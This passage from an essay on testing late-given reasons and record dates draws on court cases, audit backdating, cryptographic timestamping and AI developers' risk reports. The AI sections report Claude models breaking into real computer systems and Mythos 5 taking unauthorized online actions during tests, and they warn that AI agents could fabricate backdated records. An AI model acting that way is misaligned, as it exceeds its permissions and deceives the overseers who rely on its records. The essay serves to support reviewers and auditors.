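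*Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) describes two legitimate ways to respond when a court finds an agency's reasons inadequate. The agency can give a fuller explanation of the reasons it had at the time, or it can make a new decision for new reasons. The department ended a program in 2017 that protected people brought to the country illegally as children. In 2018 a new secretary defended that decision in a memorandum, partly on new policy grounds. The Court disregarded the new grounds because she had chosen to defend the old decision instead of making a new one.

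Justice Brett Kavanaugh disagreed. He thought the rule should stop lawyers from inventing reasons during a lawsuit, not bar an official memorandum from the head of the department. This distinction helps a reviewer because a late explanation from the executive who made the decision is better evidence than one from the company's lawyers. But the executive should still say whether the reason is new or an old one only now written down.

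### A request that the department had arranged

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), dated documents showed the Supreme Court where a reason had come from. In March 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship. He said the Department of Justice had requested the question in December 2017 because it needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

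The Justice Department's request came before the announcement, but Ross had begun to pursue the question within about a week of taking office, in early 2017. That May he complained in an email that nobody had acted on his "months old request". An aide replied that they would have to get the Justice Department to ask for the question. Commerce officials approached the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office within the Justice Department, without success. They then turned to the Justice Department's civil rights lawyers, and the department made the request after Ross spoke to the attorney general himself.

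The Court found, by five votes to four, that the stated reason seemed "contrived". Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that judges need not show "a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free". He accepted that officials may take office with firm preferences, look for support in other departments and have reasons they do not state. But Ross had given a single reason, and the record contradicted it. The Court sent the matter back, and the government dropped the question that July.

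A different majority had already held in the same case that the evidence before Ross was enough to justify adding the question, so the Court rejected a reason that was adequate on its merits. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never before overturned an agency's decision solely because it doubted the sincerity of an adequate reason, and he feared that many more accusations of insincerity would follow.

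Reviewers can reduce that danger by finding pretext only when the documents are about as clear as these were. The government's first set of records left out much of what had happened, and the parties later added more than 12,000 pages.

If Halden's launch manager had asked the biology team for a memo recommending release, a reviewer might learn little from the memo even if it had the right date. It would help to know who first proposed the reason, whether that person already wanted the release, and how the team responded to other ways of meeting its stated need. When the Census Bureau offered to discuss an alternative source of citizenship data, the Justice Department declined to meet, though it would have had good reason to listen if it really needed the data.

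### How English courts weigh late reasons

English judges accept some late reasons. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1996), a family had left Greece and applied to the council for housing. The council refused, writing that it could not confirm their account of harassment there. When the family took the council to court, an official swore that he had really refused because the family could reasonably have stayed in Greece even if their account was true. The Court of Appeal did not accept this new reason. It said that later evidence may clarify the original reasons and may occasionally correct or add to them, for example if someone left out a word by accident, but should not fundamentally change them.

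In *R (Nash) v Chelsea College of Art and Design* (2001), a student challenged a decision by her college, and Mr Justice Stanley Burnton listed the considerations that earlier cases had used. A safety reviewer can turn each one into a question.

| What the judge considered | What a safety reviewer could ask |
|---|---|
| Whether the law required reasons with the decision | Did the company's policy require a written safety argument before release? |
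| Whether the new reasons are consistent with the original ones | Does the late argument explain what the company said at launch, or replace it? |
| Whether they were the reasons of the whole committee | Did everyone who approved the release rely on this reason, or only the person now writing? |
| Whether there is a real risk that someone composed them later to support the decision | Does any document from before the release contain the reason? |
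| How long they took to appear | What had the company learned by the time it gave the reason? |
| The circumstances in which they appeared | Did the company volunteer the reason, or produce it after an accident, an accusation or a lawsuit? |
| How important the subject is | How much harm would follow if the argument is wrong? |
| How experienced the decision-makers are | Does the company employ people whose job is to record such reasons? |

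The considerations overlap, and there is no fixed number of bad answers at which a reason must be rejected. Burnton was more willing to accept reasons given while the parties were still writing to each other to clarify a decision than reasons given after a lawsuit had begun. If the law requires reasons for a decision to be valid, a court will accept late ones only in exceptional circumstances, if at all.

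The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's letter about the Davis-Besse reactor does badly on these questions. It appeared a year after the decision, when everyone knew about the hole in the lid, and it used a risk figure that officials said they had not relied on. Halden's claim about competitors' models would do worse, since it replaces the original reason and no document from before the release mentions it.

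### Ten days in March 2003

The conclusion of the British government's legal advice on invading Iraq changed first with new information and then, as far as the record shows, without it. The Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, had to decide whether United Nations Resolution 1441 already allowed Britain to use force or the Security Council would have to decide again.

| Date in 2003 | Goldsmith's view |
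|---|---|
| 14 January | Force requires a further decision by the Security Council |
| 27 February | There is a "reasonable case" for acting without one |
| 7 March | A further resolution is "the safest legal course", but there is a "reasonable case" without one |
| 13 March | The "better view" is that force is lawful without one |
| 17 March | Authority to use force exists |

Between January and February, Goldsmith spoke to Britain's ambassador to the UN and to American officials in Washington who had helped negotiate the resolution. They told him how the negotiators had understood it. This was new information relevant to the legal question, and one can see how it influenced him.

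On 7 March 2003, the Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, set out the arguments on both sides in a 13-page document for Tony Blair. He warned that a "reasonable case" did not mean he was confident a court would agree, and that acting without another resolution would require strong evidence that Iraq had failed to cooperate. On 17 March, three days before British troops invaded, he gave Parliament a written answer of a few hundred words that mentioned none of these doubts.

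The Iraq Inquiry examined the days between. The civil service and the head of the armed forces wanted a clear answer on whether the war would be lawful, since officials and soldiers could face legal consequences. Another resolution, which Goldsmith considered the safest course, was also becoming less likely because France had announced that it would vote against one. On 13 March, Goldsmith told his senior official that he had settled on the "better view".

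Goldsmith told the Inquiry that the troops and civil servants deserved more than a "reasonable case". They needed a definite answer, and a lawyer may have to give one while still in doubt, but their need for certainty did not change what the resolution meant. A reasonable case can still be more likely to lose than to win, whereas the better view should be more likely right than wrong. Goldsmith needed a legal reason to move from one to the other, and the Inquiry found no formal record made at the time of how he had reached the new view.

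The factual condition was handled in a similar way. On 14 March, Goldsmith's office asked Downing Street to confirm that Blair believed Iraq had committed further serious breaches. The next day, Blair's office replied that this was his "unequivocal" view. The Inquiry could not establish what he had based it on. It called the way the government settled the legal basis "far from satisfactory", but took no position on whether the war was legal.

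The Cabinet received the short answer of 17 March instead of the full advice of 7 March. The Inquiry thought someone should have asked Goldsmith for new written advice that explained the legal basis and the risks. The new advice could have reached the same conclusion, but it would have shown ministers how close the question was. The public did not see the full advice of 7 March until 2005.

The word "probably" also disappeared from Halden's finding about pathogens without new evidence. A chief executive's need for a yes or a no can cause such a change even if no one asks for a stronger finding.

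### Sixteen employees and one missing answer

Anthropic had promised stronger safeguards for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not. Anthropic had built automated tests to rule this ability out, but the model had reached most of their thresholds. On one set of research tasks, a score below 0.6 would have ruled the ability out, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.61. On another task, speeding up a piece of code, it achieved a 427-fold speedup. The company equated a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of expert work.

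The conclusion therefore stayed the same while its main support moved from the tests to a survey of 16 employees. Courts distrust this pattern, but Anthropic disclosed the change in the system card and called its case "more tenuous" than for any previous model. Companies that change their reasons to hide a weakness rarely disclose it. Anthropic also prepared a sabotage risk report in case the model had crossed the threshold.

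The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding, the software that helps a model with long tasks. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible. Some of those five had given other answers that conflicted with this view, such as that the model probably could not handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five. According to the system card, they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection.

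Later that month, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as "very low". It said that none of the survey participants believed the model met the threshold. It referred readers to the system card but did not mention the five original answers or the follow-up.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed this part of the report with access to some nonpublic material. It learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It suggested reporting that one participant had not directly answered and that the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%.

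The updated version, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), drops this objection because METR expected Anthropic to correct the text. METR published both versions, so readers can see both the criticism and the expected correction.

Following up with only one side can distort a survey even if every conversation is fair. Suppose that of 16 people, 4 really believe a model meets the threshold and 12 don't, and that a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. The survey records 6 yes answers, of which 3 are mistakes. If the company contacts only those 6 people, it finds the 3 mistakes and reports 3 believers, missing the fourth, who answered no by mistake. To correct this, the company can also contact some of the people who answered no, especially any whose other answers didn't fit with a no.

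METR also worried that employees may feel more pressure to give low-risk answers in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to expect that the follow-ups had put strong pressure on anyone, though it had seen only summaries of them, and it rated the problem as minor. The contradictory answers also support Anthropic's account, since employees gave those answers before anyone followed up with them.

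METR considered other faults more serious. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, the result would have been unanimous in Anthropic's favor, yet it could hardly have supported a rating of "very low". METR also doubted that people can judge AI's effect on their own work. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them faster when the tools had slowed them down. METR argued too that AI could speed up research dangerously without replacing every researcher, for instance if it ran all the experiments while people chose the direction.

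The survey's wording also leaned toward one answer. Its title mentioned the safety level at stake, and employees read in the introduction that the survey was a main input to ruling that level in or out. The most important question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR also called this problem minor, and recommended neutral wording, more participants and an answer option such as "below 1%".

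Anthropic had not decided beforehand how many yes answers would be too many. It said it would expect a model over the threshold to receive many yes answers, from staff in most or all areas of work. Five out of 16 might have fallen short of that, so the conclusion could perhaps have held with the original answers. But Anthropic would have had to argue for it, and after the follow-up no argument seemed necessary. A reviewer should report both counts and ask which one Anthropic's managers saw when they approved the model.

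METR agreed that the risk was very low but said the report's evidence was inadequate to show it. On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It based its agreement on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. Much of this evidence did not exist when Anthropic made its decision. METR kept the same conclusion for different reasons, but it said so openly and did not credit the original argument for reaching the right conclusion.

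### A rating that went up

In its risk report of 14 August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It later attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, and also used the higher rating in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1.

The report covered events up to 15 July, before the incidents became public. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents, after a mistake in a test environment gave them internet access. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during one of its tests. Anthropic could have kept the old rating and left these incidents for the next report, but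 it changed the rating within days.

Anthropic raised the rating, but the argument in the report did not change to match. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) quotes the company's statement that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", and concludes that Anthropic raised the rating because of uncertainty, not new evidence.

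That distinction seems too sharp. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) observes that Anthropic's case for safety depends partly on noticing when models misbehave, yet the company discovered its incidents only in a large review prompted by events at OpenAI. The incidents were evidence about how far to trust the argument, even if they did not refute any step in it. The blogger also thinks the argument never supported a risk rating of "very low", because one of its claims is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low".

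Anthropic published a review of the draft by an instance of Claude Mythos 5, which had access to internal documents, code and messages. According to the review, the decision to raise the rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. The review also criticized one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, it would have been worthwhile to address some of them in more detail.

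A real dispute is evidence that the rating could have gone either way, which is hard to establish from a finished document. GAO found no comparable record for the Davis-Besse decision. But the model's review took 24 minutes, and the company under review made the model. A human reviewer would want to read the messages to see whether the people who opposed the change argued about the incidents or about how the new rating would look.

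It is less clear that the rating affected any decision. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly. Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but described it as one of many exploratory versions it never intended to sell. Perhaps a "low" risk was still acceptable under the company's rules. But the counterfactual test is about decisions, and a company can honestly revise a rating even if no plausible rating would change what it does.

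The August report also corrected an earlier conclusion. Anthropic had discovered that its filters against biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors test and rate its models. About 50,000 people had produced about 133 million exchanges there. A search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, all but 62 from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate safety tests. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

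Anthropic nevertheless raised its rating of the biological risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". This is a good way to correct a record, because the old rating remains visible and the reason for the new one is dated. The company also said that the discovery made it more likely that other, similar gaps existed. A reviewer should apply that doubt to every other rating whose argument assumes that safeguards were running.

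Elsewhere in the report, the standard changed but the conclusion did not. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, but it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, the report says that the company's models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The same finding might have met the old threshold.

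thezvi accepts that a company may relax a rule when it has good evidence, but wants companies to honor thresholds even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count. Otherwise they will find a reason to excuse each crossing as they hurry toward a release.

A reviewer can check whether a new standard changes the conclusion by applying the old one to the same results. The system card for Opus 4.6 describes a case where it did not. In a trial where experts wrote instructions for making a difficult virus, Anthropic had treated an average of fewer than 4.5 critical errors out of 18 as a warning sign. After consulting experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, so a model would have to help people more to trigger the warning. Experts who used Opus 4.6 made an average of 6.6 critical errors, which is above both thresholds.

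The old wording of the novel weapons threshold could have led to a different answer. The reviewer would need to know when someone at Anthropic first proposed the new wording and which test results that person had already seen.

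## Can the dates themselves be trusted?

A reviewer needs dates to learn when someone first proposed a new threshold and which test results that person had already seen. Most of these dates come from computers the company controls. A clock may have been wrong, someone may have changed the date on purpose, or an accurate date may refer to a different event from the one the reviewer has in mind.

### Who controls each date

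| Date | Who controls it | What would corroborate it |
|---|---|---|
| Date typed on a document | The author | A copy that somebody else received at the time |
| File metadata, the creation and modification dates that a computer stores with a file | Anyone who can reset the computer's clock or edit the file's properties | Backups and copies on other people's machines |
| Version history on a shared document platform | The platform's operator, though users can start a fresh document and administrators may be able to delete an old one | The operator's own records, and comments from colleagues |
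| Author and commit dates in Git, the program most software teams use to track changes | The programmer | The time a shared server received the change, and automatic tests that ran on it |
| Server logs | The organization that runs the server | Logs kept by another organization, such as a customer |
| Email headers | The sender's computer sets the "Date" line, and each mail server on the route adds a line of its own | The copy in an outside recipient's mailbox |

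Some strange dates have ordinary explanations. When a Windows user copies a file, the copy gets a new creation date but keeps the old modification date, so it appears to have been modified before it was created. If a shared document's history starts with five finished pages arriving in one second, the author may have written them offline over several weeks.

Git's author date is supposed to show when a change was first written, and its commit date when the change was recorded in its present form. The two often differ because programmers tidy up their changes before sharing them. Git takes both dates from the programmer's computer, and the programmer can set either one to any value. Suppose Halden says that its security team fixed the pass marks for the hacking tests on 1 March. Matching Git dates would add little evidence. If the shared server first received the file containing the pass marks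 on 23 April, a day after the tests finished, the reviewer should ask which colleagues used the pass marks in March, because they would have their own copies.

A company's server logs are harder for one employee to alter, but the company itself can still alter them. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), a proposal for running AI models on users' own devices, calls such logs "self-certifying" because the organization that produces them also controls the system that could modify them. A customer's log of its first use of Heron is better evidence, since the customer has little reason to help Halden move the date.

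People who falsify one date often forget to change another. Compliance Chief 360's *PCAOB Hits Audit Partner with Record $150,000 Penalty* describes Taylor, a partner at the accounting firm SKP, who expected an inspection in 2021 by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator. Taylor spent months coordinating colleagues who altered and backdated papers from 2019 audits. The inspectors noticed that modification dates in the firm's audit software contradicted the dates on the papers.

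### Changed clocks at Deloitte Canada

Auditors sign off each working paper when they finish or review it. Until November 2016, the software at Deloitte Canada let them choose the sign-off date. An update then replaced that choice with the date on the auditor's own computer. CPAB's *Order* (2021), issued by the Canadian Public Accountability Board, Canada's audit regulator, reports that staff in Deloitte's national office realized auditors could get around the update by changing their computer clocks. The staff considered telling auditors not to, but decided against it because they could not prevent or detect the trick. They also feared that a warning would spread the idea, according to the firm's *Settlement Agreement* with CPA Ontario, the province's professional body for accountants.

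Auditors soon found the trick themselves. In September 2021, the PCAOB fined Deloitte Canada $350,000 over backdated sign-offs in at least six audits and two quarterly reviews that fell under its standards. The PCAOB said the penalty would have been "significantly larger" if Deloitte had not reported the matter and cooperated, according to Compliance Week. Deloitte neither admitted nor denied the US and Canadian regulators' findings. CPA Ontario later counted 930 backdated sign-offs by at least 35 of its members in 39 audits. This time Deloitte admitted breaking the professional code. It paid C$1.59 million in fines and costs, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Deloitte Canada Fined $1.1 Million for Backdating Audit Papers* (2023), which gives the sum in US dollars in its title.

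One of Deloitte's own quality checks prompted much of the backdating. CPAB found that teams often ran a program that flagged missing sign-offs and papers that the reviewer had apparently signed before the preparer. Somebody would then tell colleagues, including partners, to add the missing sign-offs with earlier dates. An AI company that checks the order of its own records before a review may also give its staff a list of dates to change. If staff can edit the dates, the right order in the record is weak evidence that the work was done in that order.

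The auditors said they had backdated sign-offs to show when they had really done the work. If so, they documented the work late and put a false date on it. Deloitte accepted the explanation and concluded that they had "tried to do the right thing but in the wrong way". But CPA Ontario's investigators found that many of the chosen dates did not match when the auditors had finished the work. An auditor who signs late should use the real date of signing and add a note saying when the work was complete. Some of those interviewed admitted they had wanted to avoid the trouble of writing notes.

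More than half of the backdating happened after the firm had issued its audit report, so it matters whether the auditors had done the work before then. In some cases, nobody can now tell. The computers' event logs went back six months at most. They recorded how long each clock had been wrong, up to two hours in some cases, and Deloitte took a short time as a sign that the auditor had only signed, without doing real work. But an auditor could have worked for hours with the clock set correctly and then turned it back just to sign. Deloitte found most of the cases by reviewing about 83,000 emails, which could expose only people who had written about the backdating.

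Even if every auditor meant well, the false dates destroyed the evidence that would have cleared them. A safety team that backdates an honest write-up also risks destroying the evidence that would clear it.

### Backdated stock options

Statistics can reveal false dates across many companies even if no single document looks wrong. A stock option lets an executive buy shares later at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. The lower that price, the more the option is worth. American companies used to disclose grants months after making them, so a company could look back for a day when the share price was low and write that date on the grant.

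Erik Lie (2004) examined 5,977 stock option grants to chief executives in *On the timing of CEO stock option awards*. When grants did not follow a fixed annual schedule, share prices fell by an average of 3% over the thirty trading days before the grant, after allowing for the movement of the market. They then rose by 2% in the ten days after the grant and by almost another 2% in the following twenty. Executives could have produced this pattern without false dates, by asking for options shortly before they expected good news about their company.

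Lie therefore looked at the part of each share's return that came from movements in the wider market. That part also fell before the grants and rose after them. A chief executive may know next month's earnings but can hardly know what the whole stock market will do next week. Somebody had therefore probably chosen at least some of the dates afterwards.

A rule change allowed a better test. From 29 August 2002, executives had to report a grant within two business days. If they had been timing grants using inside knowledge, the speed of reporting should not have affected the price pattern, but backdating is possible only with a delay. Heron and Lie (2006), in *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?*, found no pattern when executives reported within one day. Among slower reporters, the pattern tended to grow with the delay.

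Heron and Lie (2009), in *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated or Manipulated?*, estimated how common it was to manipulate grant dates. For each grant, they subtracted the share's return in the 20 trading days before it from the return in the 20 days after. If nobody has tampered with the dates, about half of these differences should be negative. Suppose that a fraction p of the grants are manipulated and that all of these have positive differences. The negative differences then come only from the other grants, so the fraction of all differences that are negative is q = 0.5 × (1 − p), which gives p = 1 − 2q. Among the 39,888 grants in the sample, about 43% of the differences were negative, which puts p at about 14%.

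| Grants to top executives, 1996–2005 | Estimated share manipulated |
|---|---|
| All grants | 13.6% |
| Unscheduled grants at the market price | 18.9% |
| The same, before the 2002 rule | 23.0% |
| The same, after the rule, reported on time | 7.0% |
| The same, after the rule, reported late | 19.9% |
| Grants reported within one day | 0.3% |

They also estimated that 29.2% of the 7,774 companies had manipulated at least one grant. The estimates include other tricks, such as granting options just before good news, but these seem to have added little, since the estimate for grants reported within a day was 0.3%.

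As Lie acknowledged, the method can estimate how common backdating is but cannot identify who did it. Harvard Magazine's *Insider Luck* (2007) describes a similar study of about 19,000 grants, in which 12% fell on the day with the month's lowest share price and only 4% on the day with the highest. A month has about 21 trading days, so chance alone would put roughly 5% of grants on the lowest one. More than a third of the executives whose grants fell on that day therefore probably got the date by chance.

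One AI company writes too few safety arguments for this kind of calculation, but the effect of the 2002 rule still applies. People can falsely date a document during the gap between the date it carries and the first time an outsider sees it. A reviewer can record both dates for each important document. If Halden's write-up is dated 20 April and first left the company on 6 May, somebody had sixteen days to rewrite it and keep the date. If the team sent it to an outside tester on the evening of 20 April, there were no such days.

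### Rules for late records

Auditors have to accept some late documentation, because nobody can finish a large file on the day the work ends. The PCAOB's *AS 1215*, the US standard on audit documentation, allows auditors to write up their reasoning late, but not to do the reasoning late. Before they release the report, they must complete every necessary procedure, obtain sufficient evidence and have supervisors finish their reviews. They then have at most 14 days to assemble the final file.

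After that date the auditors may not delete anything. They may add documents, but each must state when it was added, the name of the person who prepared it and why it was added. The file must also include information that contradicts the auditors' final conclusion, and a record of disagreements within the team and how the team settled them.

Until recently auditors had 45 days to assemble their final documentation. The new limit is 14 days. It applies first to firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2024, and to all other firms a year later. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly*, the regulator wanted to shorten the period in which auditors could improperly alter a file. Some auditors ignore the deadline. Accounting Today's *PCAOB sanctions Canadian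 firm over noncooperation with inspections* reports that Hay & Watson, a Vancouver firm, altered and backdated papers months after its deadline and shortly before an inspection.

AS 1215 also covers auditors who say they did the work but failed to write it down. They must demonstrate it with persuasive evidence, and "oral explanation alone" does not count, although it may clarify written evidence. Halden's biologists would have to meet the same standard for their conclusion of 28 March. Their recollection in August would not be enough, but test output from March and a message to a colleague summarizing it might be.

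The drug industry has stricter rules for raw data. In its 2018 guidance on data integrity, the US Food and Drug Administration expects records to be attributable to a person, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. "Contemporaneous" means staff record a result when they obtain it. They may not write it on scrap paper, copy it into the official notebook and throw the scrap away, because a technician could then repeat a measurement until it passed and copy only the last attempt.

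A safety argument has parts of both kinds. Computers can record the results of a model's tests as they arrive, so a developer has little excuse for reconstructing them later. People need some days to write the argument that interprets the results, so a rule like the auditors' suits it better. If Halden had closed its file on the day of the contract, the team could still have added its write-up on 20 April, noting that the conclusion dated from March.

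### How a trusted timestamp works

All these rules depend on dates that someone inside the organization could falsify. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, looked for a method that would work even if the people involved were dishonest. Their model was the laboratory notebook, with numbered pages sewn in, no blank spaces and regular notary stamps. A digital file has no pages to inspect for signs of tampering, so the method has to date the contents themselves.

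A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody can feasibly find two different files that share one. Real hashes are usually 256 bits long, but two-digit numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the biologists' conclusion of 28 March has the hash 42, Halden's contract of 10 April has 17, and the write-up of 20 April has 85. This toy system combines two hashes by multiplying the first by 7 and the second by 3, adding the results and keeping the last two digits.

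A hash chain combines each new record with everything before it.

1. The chain starts with the conclusion, at 42.
2. Halden adds the contract: 7 × 42 + 3 × 17 = 345, so the chain stands at 45.
3. Halden adds the write-up: 7 × 45 + 3 × 85 = 570, so the chain stands at 70.

If somebody at Halden later rewrites the March conclusion and its hash becomes 43, the chain comes to 52 after the contract and 19 after the write-up. Anyone who kept the number 70 can tell something has changed. But anyone who controls Halden's storage can recalculate the whole chain and claim it always ended in 19. *AuditWeave* (2026), a design for audit records of AI-assisted work, has this weakness and proposes addressing it by regularly sending the latest hash to an independent timestamping service.

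A service with thousands of customers can combine their hashes in a Merkle tree. Suppose that on 28 March Halden submits 42, and three other companies submit 26, 58 and 91. The service combines the first pair into 72 (7 × 42 + 3 × 26 = 372) and the second pair into 79 (7 × 58 + 3 × 91 = 679). It then combines 72 and 79 into 41 (7 × 72 + 3 × 79 = 741), which it publishes.

To prove the date later, Halden needs only its document and two numbers, 26 and 79. A reviewer calculates the document's hash, 42, combines it with 26 to get 72, combines that with 79 to get 41, and compares the answer with the published number. The reviewer doesn't need to see the other companies' files. With a million files in the tree, Halden would have to keep only 20 hashes. In the toy system a forger could soon find another document with the hash 42, but with 256-bit hashes this is hopeless. In *Improving the Efficiency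 and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (1992), Bayer, Haber and Stornetta suggested printing each day's final number in a newspaper, because libraries everywhere would keep copies that no forger could reach.

Most users rely on a time authority instead of a newspaper. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) sets out the standard procedure. The customer sends the authority a hash. The authority adds the time and a unique serial number, signs the result with a key it uses for nothing else, and returns it. The authority never sees the document, so Halden could stamp a confidential report on pathogens without showing it to anyone. *Policy Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities (TSAs)* (Pinkas, Pope and Ross, 2003) sets a baseline accuracy of one second or better. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report and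 opened Claude Mythos Preview to its staff. Stamps made at the time could have settled which came first.

The timestamping authority might be dishonest. Haber and Stornetta's first defense was to include in each stamp some data from the stamp before it. To backdate a document, the authority would have to insert it into a sequence whose later stamps other customers already hold. Their second defense uses no central authority. The document's hash determines which other users must sign as witnesses, so a forger can't choose accomplices. If a tenth of all users are corrupt and each stamp needs ten witnesses, a forger would have to try about ten billion hashes before finding one that selects only corrupt witnesses.

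A reviewer should also check who runs the timestamping authority, because the standard allows an organization to run one for internal use. A timestamp from an internal authority is little better evidence than a server log unless someone outside the organization also holds the hashes.

### What a timestamp leaves open

A timestamp proves that a file existed by a certain time, but the file may be much older. This rules out backdating, but a company might also want an alarming result to look newer than it is. If Halden's first hacking tests had gone badly in March, it could have waited to stamp the results until after the contract and then claimed that nobody knew of them in time. To show that a file was made after a certain moment, a company has to include something in it that nobody could have predicted beforehand, as Bayer and colleagues point out. A test log could include that day's closing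 share prices, for example.

Timestamps also don't stop a company from preparing several answers. On 28 March, Halden could stamp two memos with opposite conclusions, one that Heron adds little to what an amateur could find in a library and the other that it adds a great deal. After the launch, it could publish whichever memo suits it, with a genuine stamp. The reader is then like the listener in Yudkowsky's coin example, who hears about three heads but doesn't know how the speaker picked them.

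Haber and Stornetta's suggestion for business records would make dates much harder to fake. A company can add the hash of every document it creates to a daily log and have the log timestamped each evening. Employees can't know in March which documents will be embarrassing in August, and by then it is too late to alter them without detection. The log also helps reviewers notice missing documents. A reviewer at Halden would find two hashes from the biology team and ask to see both files. However, the log can't help a reviewer notice a missing document that nobody entered.

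A timestamp doesn't show that anyone read the file. QinetiQ could have timestamped every page of the Nimrod reports it never read. A timestamped comment in which a decision-maker questions a particular result is much better evidence that someone read it. A timestamp also doesn't show that the contents are true. The AuditWeave paper states that the system attests to what somebody recorded and can't establish whether the recording "faithfully reflected reality".

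Existing stamps can also become doubtful if somebody learns how to forge the kind of hash they rely on. The owner can prevent this by stamping the document and its old stamp together with a newer method before the old method fails. Haber and Stornetta first thought that stamping the old certificate alone was enough, but corrected the mistake in their later paper with Bayer. A developer that wants its safety records to hold up for decades has to plan for these renewals.

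### Tamper-evident records of AI tests

For an AI release, a reviewer also needs to know whether the company tested the same model that it released. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that developers' own reports of their test results provide "very little confidence" by themselves. It describes a stronger method that uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer chip that can produce evidence of what it has run. The chip calculates a hash of the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) during the tests and again once the model is in use. If the hashes match, the model is the same. The report estimated in June 2025 that this would be feasible within one to four years, but said it was unclear whether existing AI chips could be made secure enough.

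Separating Intelligence from Inference proposes a certificate for each answer a model gives, which would contain the time to the millisecond and hashes of the question, the answer and the model's weights. An auditor could check it against the chip maker's published certificate and the developer's published weights hash. If Halden had such certificates, a reviewer could confirm that a reassuring answer about pathogens came from the released version of Heron on a given day in March, but couldn't tell whether Halden had run the test forty times and kept only the best result.

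Chaining the records helps reveal deletions, because removing a record breaks the chain. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends chaining for the records of AI agents, but warns that a company's routine deletion of old data can undo the protection. The company must either keep the hashes that prove the chain is intact or accept that nobody can check the chain before a certain date. Deloitte's investigators faced a similar limit when they found only six months of event logs.

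Confidentiality is another obstacle, since developers don't want to reveal what their tests contain. Hashes hide the text, but the length of a record can still reveal information about its contents. In medicine, for example, a large record may indicate an image or a long clinical note. To prevent this, *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) proposes making all records the same size.

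*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a system for public agencies that use AI to assess grant applications. The system checks, among other things, that an independent timestamp predates any challenge to the decision. That would stop an agency from inventing a record after an applicant complains. A safety reviewer needs an earlier cutoff, because a record that Halden created in June, before anyone complained about Heron, could still have come two months after the contract.

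These proposals matter more now that AI can produce false records with little effort. Barrett and colleagues' concern about safety cases written by AI tools applies equally to the minutes, drafts and messages behind them. An AI agent could write a month of meeting notes in an afternoon, including a skeptical colleague who is gradually persuaded, and set the Git dates to match. Taylor's group at SKP took months to alter its papers and still overlooked the modification dates. Reviewers should now give less weight to a long, detailed and consistent internal record, which used to be good evidence because it took so much work to fake.

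Copies outside the company are as hard to fake as before, because a forger would still need access to a customer's mailbox or the time authority's signing key. But most honest documents never leave the company, so the lack of an outside copy is not a sign of forgery. A reviewer with limited time can pick the few documents that the order of events depends on, such as Halden's conclusion of 28 March, and ask who else received them that week.

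## What records must AI developers keep, and what have reviewers been shown?

Most of the documents that would show the order of events at an AI company stay inside the company unless a rule requires disclosure. Several rules now require developers to publish an assessment, file a summary with a regulator or open their files to an auditor. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules to inform the public about catastrophic risk, not to help a reviewer reconstruct a decision, so they provide only some of the records a reviewer needs.

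### What must exist on the day of release

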